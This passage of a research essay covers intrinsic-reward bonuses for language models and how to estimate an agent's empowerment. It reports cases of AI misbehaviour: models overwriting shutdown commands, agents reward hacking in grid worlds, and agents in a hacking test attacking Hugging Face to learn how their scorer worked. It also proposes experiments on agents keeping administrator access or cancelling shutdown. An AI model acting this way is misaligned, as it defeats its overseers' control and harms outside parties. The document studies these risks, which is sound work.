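$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the model. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11 nats, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69.

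A model could earn this bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues cap it at a fraction of the task reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the cap is a third, then a wrong answer scores at most −0.67. That is well below any correct answer, however unusual the wording. The cap prevents the kind of failure in the workshop example, where an empowerment bonus outweighed the task reward.

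They tested the bonus on a small model with 4 billion parameters. Its average score on four sets of maths problems rose from 48.2% to 50.6%. On AIME, a difficult American maths competition, accuracy rose from about 21% to 23.4%. These gains depended on reducing the bonus during training. When they kept its weight constant, the average stayed at 48.2% and the model's entropy kept fluctuating.

As a useful side effect, the bonus kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Under ordinary training, that difference gradually disappeared. Among wrong answers, the confident ones get the smallest bonus, so training discourages them most.

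Another version of CDE trains several predictors of the task reward and gives the model a bonus for responses on which their predictions differ. The bonus fades without a schedule because the predictions converge as similar responses recur. With 16 predictors, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

Other methods adapt the bonuses used in games. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how rarely the model has tried a line of reasoning, then discards isolated high values to prevent aimless exploration. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives extra weight to tokens the model generated when its uncertainty about the next token was high, and reports longer chains of reasoning. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that the balance between intrinsic and task reward needs careful tuning, and that a setting that works for one task may not work for another.

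### Rewards for confidence

Other researchers reward the opposite behaviour. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents Intuitor, a method that trains a model with a measure of its own confidence as the only reward. The idea is that a model's answers are more often right when its confidence is high, so this training can improve its reasoning without anyone supplying the answers.

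Rewarding low entropy directly can make a model's output collapse into repetition. In one comparison, a small model produced the same character whatever the prompt after only a few updates. This is the dark-room strategy in text, since repetition is easy to predict. Intuitor's measure avoided the collapse in that comparison and improved performance.

A more basic weakness of confidence rewards is that a model can become surer without becoming more accurate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that optimising these rewards can separate confidence from correctness and eventually degrade reasoning. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that they strengthen the model's initial tendencies, and describes early success followed by collapse. Training on them can therefore reinforce a wrong answer that the model already favoured.

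### Varied words and a varied world

The tokens a language model generates are its actions, so their entropy is action entropy. The input entropy discussed in earlier sections is the entropy of what comes back from the world, such as the results an agent reads after typing commands into a computer.

| What the agent does | Token entropy | Entropy of the results | Information from commands to results |
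|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of four equally likely wordings of the same command | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always types one command, which displays one of 256 random messages | 0 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Picks one of four equally likely commands with different results | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

A bonus for token entropy rewards the first and third agents equally and gives the second nothing. On a maths problem, there may be no results to vary, because the model receives only a mark for its answer. Training on such a bonus therefore gives little reason to expect a model to seek new experiences or more control.

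The two kinds of entropy are more closely linked when a model acts over many steps, because its uncertainty about what to write depends on what it has just read. A model rewarded for confidence might learn to take actions that lead to predictable situations, where the next command is obvious, and one rewarded for token entropy might learn to take actions that lead to confusing ones. Such models would behave like the surprise-minimising and novelty-seeking agents in games, but the maths experiments can't show whether this happens.

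Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling such bonuses curiosity. Their definition follows the early work of Schmidhuber, a co-author. A curious agent, in their view, predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it interacts, chooses actions it expects to improve them further, and keeps what it has learned after the text has left its working memory. For open-ended curiosity, it must also choose its own questions. They cite CDE as a method that scores the model's own output instead of the environment's response.

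Amayuelas and colleagues compare two agents investigating a new material. One generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order. The other, a curious agent, works out which experiment would best distinguish between its hypotheses, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next. They argue that current agents resemble the first, because the agents' weights stay fixed while they work and only the text in their context changes.

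This is a sound objection to the name, but it doesn't settle the safety question. A network with fixed weights can still have learned to open every file it finds. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves say that when a system's relevant workings are hidden inside the network, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the system lacks it. If developers built agents that met the group's definition of curiosity, the earlier arguments about curious machines would apply to them much more directly.

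### Estimating an agent's influence

Researchers can estimate an agent's empowerment from a record of what it did, without knowing its motives. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method for this called EELMA. It estimates effective empowerment, defined here as how much information an agent's next action carries, on average, about its state a random number of steps later.

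EELMA first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. Then, like Myers and colleagues' method for their assistant, it learns to tell real outcomes from randomly chosen ones. It does this once with the agent's action as an input and once without, and the difference gives the estimate. If including the action raises the probability of the true outcome from 1/8 to 1/2, that action contributes 2 bits.

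Song and colleagues could also compute empowerment directly in small text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly computed values. Agents that reasoned in writing before acting had much more influence than agents that didn't, at 0.19 bits compared with 0.01 in the grid world.

The researchers then tried EELMA on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. In three of four areas, models with higher empowerment earned more task reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. They found no such relationship in the fourth, online shopping, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not getting around the site. When they pooled the results, the correlation was only 0.39, although simple measures of varied behaviour did worse. The comparison covered four models,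 all much weaker than the best agents of 2026.

A customer-service benchmark exposed another limit. On airline tasks, larger models had more empowerment and earned more reward. On retail tasks, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, smaller models had more empowerment because they made up many invalid requests and got back many different error messages. The method counted this variety as influence, which is the same problem as in the earlier example of the dial and the dam.

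Song and colleagues also looked for moments when empowerment jumped. They changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in as an administrator. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. The average empowerment estimate was 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects estimation error, but the difference is large enough to be useful. Most of the evidence came from passwords, presumably because a correct username doesn't give access by itself.

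The agent needed to log in to do its task, so logging in doesn't show that it wanted control. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean power-seeking, and suggest using their method to flag influential actions for closer inspection. But the method could miss an agent that had gained administrator access and simply kept it, because that agent could score zero, like the agent waiting forever in the hall.

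Ellis and colleagues believe they were the first to train language-model agents on empowerment, and they used the human's empowerment rather than the agent's. Song and colleagues call training agents on EELMA's measure a promising direction, but warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage unsafe exploration. An agent trained on that measure would test the worry about influence much better than a model rewarded for unusual wording.

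### What agents have done

An agent's confusion can look like exploration for its own sake. In the WebArena experiments, a Qwen model left the copy of Reddit for outside addresses in 43 of 106 runs, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping with the task. Song and colleagues attribute this largely to confusion between the copy and the original. About three quarters of the outside visits were to the real Reddit or its help pages, and most of the rest were to blank pages.

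Other agents explore too little. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in simple grid worlds and found that they went straight for the nearest reward. In one world, the agent moved back and forth over a single tile to collect points instead of completing laps. Increasing the model's size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters didn't make it explore more. A strong general drive for novelty should have produced at least occasional detours.

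Resistance to shutdown is more worrying. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes tests in which models were asked to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. A 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, listed in *ShutdownMod* (2026), is titled *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, which fits an agent that stays on in order to finish its task. The models may instead have misunderstood which instruction took priority, a possibility that Rajamanoharan and Nanda raised in a 2025 post cited in *Instrumental Choices* (2026).

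According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But the researchers used questionnaires, and RLHF rewards what people prefer, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of an intrinsic bonus. The steering paper also cautions that a model's choice to keep running in an invented scenario doesn't establish a motive of self-preservation.

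Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the relevant drives in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. The motives they assess in 13 models include curiosity, defined as exploring beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. They define power-seeking as arising because it helps with an assigned objective, so it is instrumental by definition. They compare finished models from different developers, so their results can't show whether an intrinsic bonus caused any of the differences.

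The most serious recent case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents seemed to do this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

An agent rewarded only for its score has good reason to seek this information. Suppose there are four equally likely scoring rules, and an answer that passes under one fails under the others. Guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Learning the rule provides 2 bits of information and raises the chance of success to 100%, so it is worth up to three quarters of the reward. Learning 2 bits about the colour of the scorer's logo would be worth nothing to this agent, but an agent rewarded for information itself would value both facts equally.

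### Separating a drive from a strategy

An experiment could use this difference by adapting the earlier comparison of agents trained to the same task score in different ways. The agents would be copies of one language model. One group would receive only task reward. A second group would also receive a bonus for unusual text, as in CDE, a third for information gained from the environment's responses, and a fourth for the agent's own empowerment. All training would take place in a simulated computer system with no outside connection.

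The researchers would again switch off learning, and would tell each agent exactly how they would score it. During new tasks, the agent would get chances to learn something or keep some control, but taking one would slightly lower its task reward. The table gives the predictions for agents that understand these terms and care about the task.

| Opportunity | Task reward only | Added drive for information | Added drive for influence |
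|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file that would raise the score by more than it costs | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Read an unfamiliar file that can't affect the score | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| Keep administrator access that the task no longer needs | Declines | Declines, if there is nothing left to learn | Accepts |
| Cancel a shutdown due after the task is finished | Declines | Accepts, if there is more to learn | Accepts |

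Without the cost, an agent with no preference might accept by chance. The agent also has to believe what it has been told, because if it suspects a hidden scoring rule, it may read an irrelevant file to raise its score. The researchers could vary how much each file would help. If the agent reads fewer files as their value falls, and stops when their value drops below the cost, it is probably seeking information as a means to an end.

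Some agents in the first group might accept too. Marklund and colleagues showed that a flawed reward can teach an agent to value a means as an end, so ordinary task training could lead an agent to value access for its own sake, even without a bonus. The first group's acceptance rate would measure that effect, and the difference between groups would measure what each bonus added. Reliably detecting a rise in acceptance from 10% to 20% would take about 200 independent trials per group. Repeated trials of one trained model aren't independent evidence about a training method, so each group would also need several separately trained models.

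Incident investigations could provide weaker evidence sooner. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to check whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. To shed light on intrinsic drives, investigators would also have to report whether those runs used an exploration bonus, what the bonus measured, and whether it had faded by the end of training.
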